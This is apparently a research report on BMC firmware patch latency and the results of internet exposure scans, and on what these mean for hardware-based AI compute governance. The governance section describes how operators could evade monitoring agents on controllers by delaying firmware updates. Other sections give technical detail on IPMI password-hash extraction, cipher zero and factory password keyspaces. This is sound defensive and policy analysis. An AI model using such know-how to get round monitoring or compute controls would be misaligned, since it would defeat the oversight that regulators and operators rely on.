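# Patch delay and firmware upkeep in baseboard management controllers, and what they mean for AI compute governance

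## What a baseboard management controller is and how its firmware is updated

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard. Administrators use it to monitor the server, switch it on and off and repair it remotely, whatever state the server is in. Nearly every server in a data centre has one, including the servers that hold the graphics processors (GPUs) on which companies train and run large AI models. For most of their history, BMCs interested only system administrators and security researchers, but they have lately come up in discussions of compute governance, meaning proposals to oversee AI development through the hardware it needs. Some of those proposals would place a monitoring or enforcement program on the BMCs that data centres already own. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on how well people maintain the BMC's firmware,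 the software on its own flash chip, and on how long fixes take to arrive.

### The hardware and what a login reaches

The BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage and list of user accounts, and on most products its own copy of Linux. According to Moore's August 2026 conference talk, *Lights Out*, the controller runs on a standby circuit that is live whenever the server is plugged in. It therefore starts before the server does and keeps responding after the server shuts down, stopping only when the mains power is cut. The processor is modest. Supermicro, a large server maker, uses the ASPEED AST2600 chip on its recent boards, which has two ARM Cortex-A7 cores, a design also used in cheap smartphones. That is plenty for reading temperatures, voltages and fan speeds and for serving a web page.

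A single administrator login to the BMC gives access to the server's keyboard and screen, its text console, its power switch, the disk image it starts from, and the firmware update function. CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* (2013), a US government alert, equates this with physical access to the server, because anyone with the login can restart the machine and install a new operating system. Reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing its disks does not change the BMC, because the BMC's firmware and accounts are stored on a chip separate from those disks.

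The separation between the two computers is incomplete, however. Moore found that on HPE's iLO 4 controllers, and on controllers running the open-source OpenBMC firmware, anyone with full rights on the server's operating system can manage the BMC over an internal channel without a BMC password. Manufacturers provide this access for convenience. As a result, anyone who controls either the server or its BMC tends to control the other too.

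AI servers depend on the BMC as much as other servers do. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes the company's DGX H100 system as relying on its BMC to operate at scale. Dell installs firmware on NVIDIA's H100 GPU board through Dell's own controller. Its *PowerEdge* support note warns that this update can fail when the server is off, because the controller then does not list the GPU board. In a September 2026 setup guide for a current GPU server, Cisco tells users to configure the BMC and upgrade firmware before installing the operating system.

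A BMC reaches the network in one of two ways. Some boards give it a dedicated management port with its own cable, so network staff can place it on an isolated network with separate access rules. On other boards it shares the server's ordinary port, and the server's network card passes along traffic addressed to the controller. The server and controller then share one cable and one set of access rules, written for the server. Many boards support both arrangements, and a controller can switch from one to the other without anyone intending it. Caltech's *IPMI Information*, a page for the university's administrators, warns that a BMC whose dedicated port has no cable in it may fall back on the shared one, and mentions controllers that turned up on public networks without the administrator's knowledge. An operator therefore cannot rely on the network diagram alone to determine exposure, meaning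 whether a controller answers on a network that an attacker can reach.

Most controllers go by a brand name. HPE sells Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), Dell sells iDRAC, Lenovo sells the XClarity Controller (XCC), and Supermicro's product is usually just called "Supermicro IPMI". Each of these server makers releases BMC firmware for its own models. Server makers also adapt code from MegaRAC, made by the firmware supplier AMI, and from OpenBMC, an open-source project. The trade publication SecurityWeek names Asus, Gigabyte, Huawei, Lenovo and Nvidia among the companies with AMI's firmware in their devices, along with Dell and HPE, which have firmware families of their own. A server's brand therefore doesn't establish whose firmware it runs. For example, HPE's Cray XD670, a GPU server, was one of the machines in which researchers confirmed a serious flaw in AMI's firmware.

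### From reported flaw to installed fix

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium published *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, which described how a remote attacker could get past the MegaRAC login. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-54085 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

Someone who finds a firmware flaw normally reports it privately to the supplier and withholds the details while the supplier works on a fix. With BMCs, this stage can involve many companies. Before two security conferences in August 2026, the network security firm runZero announced in *Lights Out BMC Research* that it had found flaws in eight implementations, including iLO, iDRAC, MegaRAC and OpenBMC. It said it would publish the details as each disclosure process ended.

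The supplier then corrects its code. AMI released its patches for CVE-2024-54085 on 11 March 2025, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The patches alone fixed almost nothing in data centres, because operators do not usually install AMI's code directly. Each server maker has to merge the correction into its own version, build it for each affected model, and test it, because a faulty BMC update can make a server impossible to manage remotely. HPE and Lenovo had done so by the time of the report, but customers of other makers still had no update to install.

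Still more vendors may be involved. In 2020 NVIDIA published nine fixes for the BMC firmware of its DGX servers, which are built for AI work. The researcher who found the flaws told Threatpost that NVIDIA used a Quanta Computer controller board running AMI's software, so NVIDIA had to press several vendors for a repair. One of the flaws was a cryptographic key that was the same in every copy of the firmware. Owners of the DGX-1 and DGX-2 could install a fix for it at once, but NVIDIA told owners of the newer DGX A100 to expect theirs in the second quarter of 2021.

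Once the server maker has posted new firmware on its support site, whoever runs the servers has to install it. BMC updates arrive separately from other software updates, and CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, counts them among the protections that organisations often overlook. In joint guidance relayed by the hardware company SoftIron, CISA and the National Security Agency recommend checking for new versions monthly or quarterly and installing them during planned downtime. Some servers need a full restart afterwards, while others restart only the BMC. The difference matters a lot when a machine is in the middle of a long computation. Eclypsium said that patching the vulnerability it discovered was "a non-trivial exercise, requiring device downtime."

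Finally, the operator should check that the update was installed. The usual check is to read the version number the controller reports, but that number comes from the controller's own firmware, so malicious firmware can falsify it. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that analysts found on HPE controllers in 2021, which simulated a firmware upgrade while remaining in place. A more reliable check requires attestation, a cryptographically signed measurement of what the device has loaded, which not every controller can produce.

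Some operators shorten the chain by building their own firmware. Cloudflare, which runs a large worldwide network, adopted OpenBMC partly to do this and respond faster to new flaws. Its engineers later changed the firmware on their GPU servers without waiting for the hardware manufacturer. An operator that does this takes over the server maker's part of the work, including testing, and needs engineers whom most server buyers do not employ.

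### Patch latency

The word "delay" covers several different intervals in discussions of firmware, and it helps to fix the terms. Patch latency is the time from public disclosure of a flaw to installation of a working fix on a given controller. It has two parts:

patch latency = vendor lag + installation lag

Vendor lag runs from the day a flaw is publicly disclosed to the day the server maker releases a fix for the affected model. Installation lag runs from that release until the operator has the fix running and working on a given controller. If a flaw becomes public on 1 March, the maker releases fixed firmware on 30 April and the operator installs it on 28 August, vendor lag is 60 days and installation lag is 120 days, for a total patch latency of 180 days.

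The supplier's release date ends neither vendor lag nor installation lag. AMI released its fix for CVE-2024-54085 on 11 March, but vendor lag continued for every model whose maker had not yet shipped one. Neither lag includes the private period before disclosure, although the flaw exists throughout that period and someone else may find it. If the parties coordinate well, the maker releases its fix on or before the day of disclosure, and vendor lag is zero or negative. Vendor lag is measured per model and installation lag per machine, so one data centre with servers from four makers can have a wide range of latencies for the same flaw. If a model has passed its end of support, vendor lag never ends, because the maker issues no more firmware for it.

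Official deadlines use yet another starting point, the date CISA adds a flaw to KEV, its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* record, CISA added the AMI flaw on 25 June 2025 and set 16 July, three weeks later, as the date for action. The listing came 106 days after AMI's patch, so an agency that met the deadline on its last day would have finished 127 days after the patch was released.

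### What a patch can and cannot cure

Patch latency is a meaningful measure only for weaknesses that new firmware can fix. CVE-2024-54085, a coding error, is one example. Others are the 18 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA's security team found in a widely used AMI firmware package. The team reported them to AMI, which patched them and coordinated the fixes with its customers.

Other weaknesses come from settings. IPMI, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, is the older standard protocol for managing servers through the BMC. Version 2.0, from 2004, includes an option called "cipher 0" that lets a user in without a valid password. In its 2013 alert, the government noted that many devices shipped with this option on, and told administrators to turn off both it and anonymous logins. Unchanged factory passwords are another weakness of this kind. An administrator can fix all of these in minutes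 without new firmware. A firmware update may well leave them in place, since it generally keeps the existing configuration, so a fully updated controller can still be insecure.

The IPMI standard itself also has weaknesses. The best known is CVE-2013-4786, which NIST's *CVE-2013-4786 Detail* dates to July 2013 and rates 7.5 out of 10 for severity. To log in over the network under IPMI 2.0, a user first names an account. The controller replies with a value computed from that account's password, before the user has shown any knowledge of the password. Anyone who obtains this value can test guesses against it on their own computer, as fast as that computer allows, and the controller cannot detect the guesses or lock the account. A weak password can be guessed quickly, while a long random one may hold out indefinitely. Moore explains that the controller also needs the actual password to compute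 the value, so it must store every IPMI password in a recoverable form, whereas well-designed systems keep only a scrambled version that nobody can reverse.

This flaw is in the IPMI protocol itself, so vendors can't fix it by correcting their code. According to Debian's *CVE-2013-4786* entry, any correctly implemented device is vulnerable. HP's bulletin to iLO customers, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, stated that there was no resolution, and Dell's *Data Domain* support article, last revised in August 2025, still reads "There is no patch for this vulnerability". Dell advises operators to turn off IPMI over the network or, failing that, to choose strong passwords and isolate the controllers. Turning the protocol off works, but the operator loses its function, and tools that manage older servers may rely on it. In practice many operators leave it on. NVIDIA's team confirmed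 the flaw in the firmware it examined, and internet scans still find it on thousands of machines.

Cipher 0 is also part of the IPMI 2.0 standard, but a device may refuse it, whereas it must send the password-derived value to comply with the standard. Redfish, the newer web-based standard for the same purpose, avoids this problem by logging users in differently. Redfish implementations can still have ordinary programming errors, such as CVE-2024-54085 in MegaRAC's Redfish interface.

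This sorting matters more than the severity scores when interpreting statistics on BMC security. A count of controllers affected by CVE-2013-4786 is evidence of exposure and of which protocols operators leave running. It is not evidence of slow patching, because controllers with the newest firmware would be counted too.

### A governance agent on the controller

A governance agent is a program on the controller that reports on or restricts AI computing for a party other than the operator, such as a regulator or the members of a treaty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts hardware mechanisms into monitoring (detecting what the hardware is doing), verification (proving a claim about it) and enforcement. On a BMC, monitoring might mean recording power draw and GPU readings and sending signed summaries to an inspector. Verification might mean confirming that a server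 has the number of GPUs its owner declared, and enforcement might mean refusing to power the server on without a current licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a related but more ambitious design, in which a dedicated "guarantee processor" sits beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and can apply a set of rules. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

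Controllers that are already in place are attractive mainly because dedicated hardware is slow to arrive. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that new circuitry in AI chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without it at the frontier of AI development, whereas changes to firmware and software are the quickest to deploy. Among the existing parts that could be reprogrammed or swapped, they discuss the BMC, and in particular a plug-in version called the Datacenter Secure Control Module. It has little effect on the speed of the AI chips, it already has readings such as power use, and a technician can replace it without replacing the motherboard. They also note that the module sits off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Limited computing power is another drawback. Ideally, they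 say, a guarantee processor could recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which is far beyond the capacity of two Cortex-A7 cores. An agent on today's BMCs would have to be limited to simple tasks, such as measuring power use and cutting power, rather than checking the chips' work.

Such an agent faces two adversaries. The first is an outside intruder, either a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, who breaks into the controller to spy on the server or sabotage it. The intruder might then also silence the agent or misuse its power to shut machines down. The operator and the governing party both want to keep this intruder out, so prompt patching serves them both.

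The other is an operator who wants to evade the agent. This operator doesn't need to break in, because operators hold the administrator passwords, keep the server in their own building, and decide which firmware to install and when. Designers of confidential computing, which protects data from the owner of the machine that processes it, already plan for this kind of adversary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, assumes an adversary who controls the host and can act on the GPUs through the BMC. How much such an operator could do depends on its resources, so Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, non-state groups, and states. But even a firm without great skill can delay an update. A known flaw in the controller is useful to an operator trying to evade the agent, so a long installation lag may be deliberate.

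Petrie and colleagues propose requiring their own device, the guarantee processor, to install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, or else block the chip from running. The same rule on a BMC could limit installation lag to about three months, provided that the operator could not tamper with the rule. It would not reduce vendor lag, because a controller cannot install firmware that its maker has not released.

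## Internet scans: how many controllers can be reached

An outside intruder must reach a controller over a network before exploiting a flaw in it. The public internet is the easiest network to study because anyone can send a short message to any public address and record the reply. Researchers have counted exposed BMCs this way since 2013. Their totals range from about 1,000 to about 300,000, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they set out to count.

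### How a scan finds and identifies a controller

A scan starts from a list of addresses. The list can be all of the roughly four billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet numbering scheme, or it can come from a search engine such as Shodan, which scans the internet continuously and lets users search the replies. For *Lights Out*, Moore ran 79 Shodan queries, one for each class of device. Typical queries matched web pages titled "Integrated Lights-Out" or certificates with "idrac-" in the name. Together they returned 170,869 unique addresses. Moore's own scanner then tried each address on 63 ports, the numbered channels on which network services listen, and 126,151 addresses answered.

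An open port does not identify a device. IPMI normally uses port 623, but Redfish uses port 443, as does nearly every secure website. Moore searched Shodan for a port used by one brand of serial equipment, and the search returned 10,400 records, almost all irrelevant. Adding the name of the manufacturer's software reduced the results to 511.

The scanner therefore has to identify a device from what it sends to anyone who connects without a password. Login pages carry product names, and many controllers still use their factory-installed certificate. An IPMI controller also responds to a few requests before login. One of the responses is a 16-byte identifier, in which Dell encodes the server's service tag, HPE a part number and serial number, and Supermicro a code for the type of board. Moore's scanner applied 148 identification rules and ranked them by reliability in case they gave conflicting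 results.

### Counts from 2013 to 2025

*Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management* (Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman, 2013) reports an early census by a University of Michigan team. On 7 May 2013, the team scanned all public addresses and downloaded the certificates of the secure web servers it found. It then picked out the certificates that Supermicro, Dell and HP install by default. Supermicro's were easy to spot because they contained an e-mail address at either the company itself or ATEN, which wrote Supermicro's BMC firmware. The team counted more than 100,000 controllers and spot-checked login pages for false matches. This method misses other makers' controllers and any whose administrator had replaced the factory certificate, so the true number was probably higher.

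Moore, then at the security company Rapid7, arrived at a larger figure in the same year. Dark Reading reported around 300,000 servers at risk, and more than 100,000 with at least one of six specific flaws. Dan Farmer, who had published several of IPMI's weaknesses that year, worked from Moore's list. In *Linda and Doris rule the 'net*, he describes collecting certificates from "a bit over 300K systems suspected of running IPMI". Because these systems were only suspected of running IPMI, the list is bound to include some devices that are not BMCs.

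Later counts were narrower. On 6 November 2013, Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* reported over 35,000 Supermicro IPMI interfaces on the public internet, but didn't describe how the company had counted them. In 2019 Eclypsium found about 47,000 exposed Supermicro controllers. The two figures can't be used to measure growth because Eclypsium was looking for a different service, the one that lets an administrator attach a disk image remotely.

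Two counts of exposed servers running AMI's MegaRAC firmware followed the disclosure of CVE-2024-54085, the login bypass, in 2025. Eclypsium found a little over 1,000 through Shodan, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gave 4,110. Censys, which runs a search engine similar to Shodan, inferred the firmware from certificates that it believed AMI had issued. Both figures count exposed machines, whether or not they are vulnerable. Censys could not read firmware versions from outside, so it advised treating every device with a reachable Redfish interface as potentially vulnerable. Both counts may also miss some MegaRAC machines, because a server maker that adapts AMI's code can put its own name on the login page and certificate.

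### Two scans in 2026

On 6 May 2026 the security company Lava used Shodan to count 36,872 public addresses that answered IPMI requests. BTW Media reported that 24,650 of them, or 66.9 percent, returned at least one password-derived value before login. This behavior is a weakness in the IPMI standard, CVE-2013-4786, that lets an outsider test password guesses offline.

Lava then tested password guesses against the hashes it had collected. For 6,240 addresses, a weak password matched an account with an empty username, and for 2,340 a common password matched a named account such as ADMIN. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) adds that Lava judged about a third of the hashes crackable using public word lists or predictable factory password formats. A matching password would normally let an intruder in, but these matches don't show that anyone logged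 in, and BTW Media rightly warns against treating a reply, a recovered password, a login and a compromise as the same event.

One HPE iLO 4 controller showed evidence of an intrusion. Its login page displayed a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin and claiming that the server's data was encrypted. Nobody has confirmed the encryption, but somebody had gained enough control to rewrite the page.

The result closest to AI computing came from a US company that rents out GPU servers and permits outside testing of its internet-facing systems. Two neighbouring addresses there led to controllers on current Supermicro boards that still had their factory passwords. Since November 2019, Supermicro has shipped affected new systems with individual passwords instead of the old shared default. Each password has ten capital letters, giving 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, combinations. Lava estimated that eight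 GPUs could test them all against a captured value in about an hour, although there are more than enough combinations to protect against guessing at the login page. The researchers recovered both passwords, stopped without logging in and told the provider the same day, and the provider closed the exposure. Supermicro told Lava that it would consider longer passwords, or a wider range of characters, on future hardware.

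Moore's scan was broader and covered any device that manages other equipment remotely, over any of several protocols. Of the 126,151 addresses that answered, Moore classified 83,659 as BMCs, 27,796 as decoys and 6,345 as serial console servers, while 6,754 fitted no category. The rest were mostly power strips and remote keyboard-and-screen switches. Moore found IPMI at 40,634 addresses, and 24,129 of those gave out a password-derived value. Redfish answered at 84,765 addresses, which is more than the number of BMCs, so at least 1,106 of them must belong to other categories.

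The same talk gives a second set of totals for the public internet, with 125,430 devices, 82,455 BMCs and 50,945 addresses answering IPMI. The first two are within about 2 percent of the figures above, but the third is a quarter higher, and Moore doesn't explain why. The earlier set has the fuller breakdown and is safer to cite.

runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, which publicized the talk, previewed results from over 140,000 devices, with three in four IPMI hosts leaking passwords and system data. TechSpot's coverage of the talk reported more than 86,000 exposed BMCs, as many as 75,000 of them with CVE-2013-4786. The 75,000 figure is inconsistent with both sets of totals, because no more than 51,000 public addresses answered IPMI.

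The scans roughly agree on how many addresses give out password-derived values. Lava found 24,650, and Moore found 24,129 in one set of totals and 23,288 in the other. Both teams took addresses from Shodan, however, so the counts are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence. The proportion of IPMI hosts affected varies much more, from 46 to 67 percent, because the researchers disagree about how many hosts answer IPMI.

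### Why the totals differ

| Source of the count | Date | What was counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonkoski and Halderman | May 2013 | Supermicro, Dell and HP controllers with factory certificates | over 100,000 |
| Moore, in Dark Reading | 2013 | Servers at risk through IPMI or the BMC | about 300,000 |
| Rapid7 | November 2013 | Supermicro IPMI interfaces | over 35,000 |
| Eclypsium | 2019 | Supermicro controllers with remote disk service | about 47,000 |
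| Eclypsium, in BeyondMachines | 2025 | MegaRAC servers listed by Shodan | over 1,000 |
| Censys | July 2025 | Devices with certificates attributed to AMI | 4,110 |
| Lava, in BTW Media | May 2026 | Addresses answering IPMI | 36,872 |
| Moore | 2026 | BMCs of any make, over any protocol | 83,659 |

The choice of protocol has a large effect on the count. Lava covered only IPMI, so its count would miss a controller on which the operator had turned IPMI off and left Redfish on. Shadowserver, which compiles reports of exposed services, has an IPMI report with the same limitation, as it lists hosts whose port 623 is open to the internet. Even within one protocol, the total depends on which message the scan sends. In Moore's scan, 37,550 hosts answered the simplest IPMI message, which checks whether anything is there, but only 25,371 listed the login methods they supported.

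The count also depends on which addresses are scanned. A search by product name finds only devices whose responses name the product, which probably explains part of the fourfold difference between the two MegaRAC counts, although they were also taken months apart. Scanning all IPv4 addresses avoids this problem but produces more false matches. Neither method covers IPv6, the newer numbering scheme, which has far too many addresses to scan in full.

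A newer complication is decoys, machines that security researchers and companies set up to imitate vulnerable devices and watch attackers. A simple scan cannot distinguish them from real controllers. In 2013 Bonkoski and Halderman listed an IPMI decoy among their ideas for future work. By 2026 decoys made up 22 percent of the addresses that answered Moore. Moore's scanner looked for nine signs of a decoy, such as an address that resembled two makes of BMC or had twelve or more open ports. Such tests are imperfect. A threshold of ten ports would have excluded genuine controllers, and Moore dropped two other tests because they flagged real devices that shared an address. Moore's percentages include decoys. Excluding them raises the BMC share of responding devices from 66 to 85 percent. Neither press account of Lava's study mentions any attempt to remove decoys, so some of the 36,872 may not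 be controllers.

Finally, the number of addresses a scan finds can differ from the number of machines. Several controllers can share one public address at a hosting company, in which case the scan counts too few. An address can also pass from one customer to another, so a scan that runs over several days may count a machine twice. BTW Media adds that an address count does not show how many operators or data centres are involved.

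The scans differ so much in method that it is hard to tell how exposure has changed since 2013, but IPMI exposure has probably fallen a good deal. The drop from around 300,000 suspected hosts to about 40,000 is too large for shared addresses to explain, and decoys would tend to inflate the later number. Moore's reliance on Shodan in 2026 could account for part of the drop, but in a second talk Moore listed both Shodan and an IPv4 scan for IPMI as sources, which makes large omissions less likely. *Internet-Exposed Server BMCs in 2026*, an unfinished draft on GitHub, also describes exposure as moving from IPMI towards Redfish.

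The evidence for a decline in reachable controllers overall is weaker. The Michigan team found over 100,000 from three makers, and thirteen years later Moore found 83,659 from all makers. Some operators seem to have closed the IPMI port but left the web interface open. Closing the port stops outsiders from obtaining the password-derived values, but anyone who knows of a flaw in the controller's Redfish code could still exploit it through the web interface.

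### Cipher zero: listed and usable weaknesses

A controller can list cipher zero, the IPMI option that switches authentication off, without being exploitable through it. Many controllers send a list of the cipher suites they support to anyone who requests it, before login. A cipher suite is a numbered combination of methods for checking the password and protecting the traffic, and suite 0 has no method for either. In Moore's scan, 20,017 hosts listed suite 0. That is 49 percent of the hosts that answered IPMI, or 79 percent of the 25,371 that answered the cipher suite query.

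Moore then tested whether the option worked, and only 697 hosts, or 3.5 percent of those that listed it, completed a session without a password. A likely explanation is that the list shows which suites the firmware supports, while a separate setting determines what rights each suite grants. A manufacturer or administrator can remove those rights and leave the suite on the list. The count of 697 may be somewhat low, because cipher zero still requires a valid account name and a scanner will not always know one, but this is unlikely to explain why nearly thirty times as many hosts listed the option.

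The GitHub draft's scan found an even lower rate, confirming cipher zero as usable on 13 hosts, or 0.03 percent of the total. The two results differ by a factor of about fifty, so the tests or the populations must have differed in some important way, but usable cases were rare in both.

*Internet-Exposed Server BMCs in 2026* goes further and concludes that the industry fixed cipher zero across the installed base between 2013 and 2026. It cites a fall in the share of hosts listing the option, from about 47 percent in Moore's 2013 data to 27.6 percent. The comparison is weak because the 2013 figure is a share of hosts with IPMI 2.0, while the later one is a share of all hosts in the scan. Moore's figure for 2026, 49 percent of IPMI hosts, is close to the 2013 figure. More importantly, the draft found no earlier study that had tested whether the option worked. It may already have been unusable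 on most controllers in 2013, and there is no way to check now. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that few exposed controllers accept cipher zero today.

Counts of controllers that accept logins with no username also need caution. According to the notes for Moore's scanner, such an account may have no rights, and the scanner does not check this by default. Moore found 7,614 hosts that accept these logins, 18.7 percent of those answering IPMI, and Lava's 6,240 matches for empty usernames are a similar share of its total. Headline figures for "vulnerable" controllers often combine weaknesses that someone has tested with others that a device only lists.

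### What a scan cannot show

Scans cannot show what share of all servers is exposed, because they count only the devices that answer. But even if only 10 million servers in the world had a BMC, which is surely too low, Moore's count of 83,659 would be under 1 percent of them. The great majority of controllers are therefore not directly reachable from the public internet, and the exposed ones are an unusual minority. Supermicro made more than half of the controllers in Lava's data, but this does not show that its customers are more careless than others, because we don't know how many of each maker's servers are in use, or where.

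The minority of controllers exposed to the internet are also a poor sample of the rest, so rates measured on them should not be applied to a data centre's private management network. Moore found easily exploitable weaknesses less often on the internet than on internal networks, and attributes this to survivor bias. Presumably attackers find the weakest exposed controllers quickly, and their owners then repair them or take them offline. The mix of equipment also seems to differ. About two-thirds of the password-derived values Moore collected from the internet used the old MD5 algorithm, compared with 0.1 percent of those from internal networks.

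Scans also provide little information about patching. The IPMI command that returns a controller's firmware version normally requires a login, and Moore found only 900 internet hosts that answered it without one. Many HPE controllers, however, publish their version openly. According to the GitHub draft, 97 percent of 2,260 exposed iLO 4 controllers did so, and a 2022 study of iLO firmware also used such version numbers. But a version number shows only what is installed on the day of the scan, not when the operator installed it. To estimate installation lag, researchers would have to scan the same controllers repeatedly and note when the version changed, and they would lose track of some machines as addresses were reassigned.

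Most of the counts come from Rapid7, Censys, Eclypsium and runZero (which Moore founded), companies that sell products for finding or protecting exposed devices. runZero's announcement of the research even includes a search that its customers can run. These companies benefit from alarming totals, which is a reason to prefer their detailed breakdowns to their headline totals, but it does not make the counts wrong. The Michigan census was not tied to a product, and it produced one of the larger figures.

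Scans reveal least about AI data centres. Lava's two controllers show that a GPU provider can leave current hardware on the public internet with factory passwords, but two cases are too few to estimate how common this is. A scan usually cannot show what a controller's server is used for, or even locate the server. Moore tried to match controllers with the machines they manage and succeeded for 2,758 out of 87,735, about 3 percent. Large AI companies may well keep nearly all their controllers on private networks, where no outside scan would find them. Scans then could not distinguish a company with well-separated, fully updated controllers from one whose controllers were years out of date and reachable from every server in the building.

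## Firmware versions and settings found on deployed controllers

Most of the public evidence on the age of running firmware concerns HPE's iLO, because few other controllers show their firmware version before login. It consists of three counts of iLO controllers on the internet, all from early 2022, and an inventory of company networks that Moore presented in August 2026.

### iLO controllers on the internet in 2022

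HPE has sold iLO in numbered generations, each with its own series of firmware versions. Kopriva (2022), in *Over 20 thousand servers have their iLO interfaces exposed to the internet*, used Shodan to search for the small icons that iLO login pages display in a browser tab, and found 22,120 public addresses after removing false matches. Of these, 84 belonged to the first generation and 567 to iLO 2. The other 21,469 belonged to iLO 3, 4 and 5, which share the same most common icon.

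Many of the iLO 4 controllers ran firmware older than version 2.53, in some cases much older. Version 2.53 fixed CVE-2017-12542, a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 that let an outsider bypass the login with little effort. Their operators had gone more than four years without installing this critical fix. Kopriva calls the number "significant" but does not give a figure or a rate.

Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, published after the discovery of malware on HPE controllers, reported 7,799 iLO controllers found through Shodan, about a third of Kopriva's total. Their firmware ranged from iLO 3 version 1.26 to iLO 5 version 2.6. Eclypsium did not describe its search, but it may have counted only controllers that displayed a version number, which would explain the smaller total.

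Of the 7,799 exposed servers, about 95 percent were old, with 5,126 using iLO 4 and 2,322 using iLO 3. These figures do not show how often the firmware was updated, although Eclypsium took them as further evidence that BMC firmware is "rarely updated". Each iLO generation is different hardware, so a firmware update cannot turn an iLO 3 into an iLO 4, and any of the 5,126 could have been running the newest iLO 4 firmware.

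### What happened after owners were warned

About two weeks before publishing, Kopriva e-mailed the member teams of FIRST and TF-CSIRT, two international associations of incident-response teams, and included searches they could run on their own networks. When Kopriva repeated the original searches, they returned 21,523 addresses, a drop of 597, or 2.7 percent. Two weeks is a short time for a response team to trace an owner and the owner to act. The drop also measures only exposure, so a controller that had the latest firmware but was still on the internet would be in the second count.

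DIVD, a Dutch group that scans for vulnerable systems and warns their owners, got a very different result in the same weeks. It found 8,315 addresses of vulnerable iLO systems on 1 January 2022, sent its first warnings on 7 January, and found 281 addresses on 15 February, a fall of 97 percent (Janssen, 2022, *Report DIVD-2021-00039*). Janssen does not say whether owners updated their controllers, disconnected them or simply blocked the scanner, so the fall may not reflect remarkably fast patching.

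It is also unclear what DIVD counted as vulnerable. *DIVD-2021-00039*, the group's case file by Hulshof, lists iLO 4 and all earlier generations as at risk. The first count is close to the 7,448 iLO 3 and iLO 4 controllers in Eclypsium's data, which suggests that DIVD counted old hardware whatever its firmware. If so, the second count is hard to believe, because 2,260 iLO 4 controllers were still exposed in 2026, according to the GitHub draft discussed earlier. Kopriva's total also barely changed in late January, so there is no sign that owners disconnected controllers en masse. Perhaps DIVD used a narrower definition for the second scan, or the scan missed many controllers. Either way, the 97 percent figure is not a reliable patching rate.

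### Settings inside company networks

Moore's inventory covers 130,448 devices on internal networks, all but 18 of them BMCs. In a companion talk, Moore describes the data only as an "Anonymized Sample" and doesn't explain how organisations came to be included. The most likely source is customers of runZero, Moore's company. If so, the sample over-represents organisations that pay to keep track of their equipment, and the average company may maintain its BMCs less well.

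IPMI responded on 72,996 of the devices (56 percent), and 61,817 of those (85 percent) disclosed a password-derived value before login. The share was 46 to 59 percent in Moore's two sets of internet figures. New firmware does not remove this weakness, so the figures reflect how operators configure their controllers. Operators who have put their controllers on internal networks often leave IPMI on.

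Other weak settings were much less common. Moore's scanner used cipher zero to open a session without a password on 1,576 internal devices, about 2 percent of those that responded to IPMI. Many more, 40,205, listed cipher zero as an option. Another 3,239 accepted a login with no username. At least 3,065 devices still had a factory password that the maker prints in the manual and uses on every unit. Of these, 1,442 were Dell's and 1,138 had AMI or ASRock firmware.

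Moore also estimated how many internal devices an intruder could easily take over without knowing a password. Weaknesses known before the 2026 research made this possible on 10,776 devices, or 8.3 percent, and the newly discovered flaws raised the number to 38,119, or 29.2 percent. The companion talk gives 12 percent instead of 8.3 percent, perhaps because it includes default and weak passwords. The increase from the new flaws doesn't reflect slow patching, since operators can't install a fix for a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about.

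TechSpot quotes Moore as calling BMCs an "under-patched" attack surface. That may well be right, but Moore's published tables give firmware versions for only one small group of controllers, which Moore selected by password.

### Factory passwords and firmware on the same machines

HPE gives each iLO its own factory password and prints it on a pull tab on the server. Moore collected password-derived values for the Administrator account from 14,579 iLO controllers and tested them offline against the formats HPE uses. This recovered an apparent factory password for 694 controllers at 84 organisations. Only six of these controllers were on the public internet.

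| Generation | Controllers tested | On factory password | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLO 4 | 7,816 | 669 | 8.56% |
| iLO 5 | 4,185 | 1 | 0.02% |
| iLO 6 | 2,342 | 0 | none recovered |
| Older or unidentified | 236 | 24 | 10.2% |

An administrator can also choose an eight-digit password, so Moore checked whether the recovered ones were set at the factory. Eight-digit passwords made up 17.2 percent of those recovered from iLO controllers but only 0.22 percent of those from other makers' devices, although Moore had used the same guesses on both. Of the 686 values, 679 appeared on only one controller, whereas administrators tend to reuse a password across many machines. Moore also excluded 18 controllers whose passwords looked like dates or repeated patterns.

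The table's low figures for newer servers do not establish that their owners change the passwords. HPE has used two password formats. Moore tested all 100 million (10⁸) possible eight-digit passwords. The other format uses eight characters drawn from 34 letters and digits, which gives about 1.8 trillion (34⁸) possibilities, and nobody has searched them all. A controller with an unchanged password in this second format would usually go undetected. Moore therefore warns that a zero for a newer generation reflects an incomplete search. For the same reason, 8.56 percent is a minimum for iLO 4.

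Moore then looked up the firmware version recorded for each of the 694 controllers.

| iLO 4 firmware version | Controllers |
|---|---|
| 2.82 (the last HPE issued) | 269 |
| 2.81 | 22 |
| 2.80 | 52 |
| 2.78 | 69 |
| 2.77 | 21 |
| 2.70 | 62 |
| 2.61 | 28 |
| 2.40 | 26 |
| Other or unrecorded | 145 |

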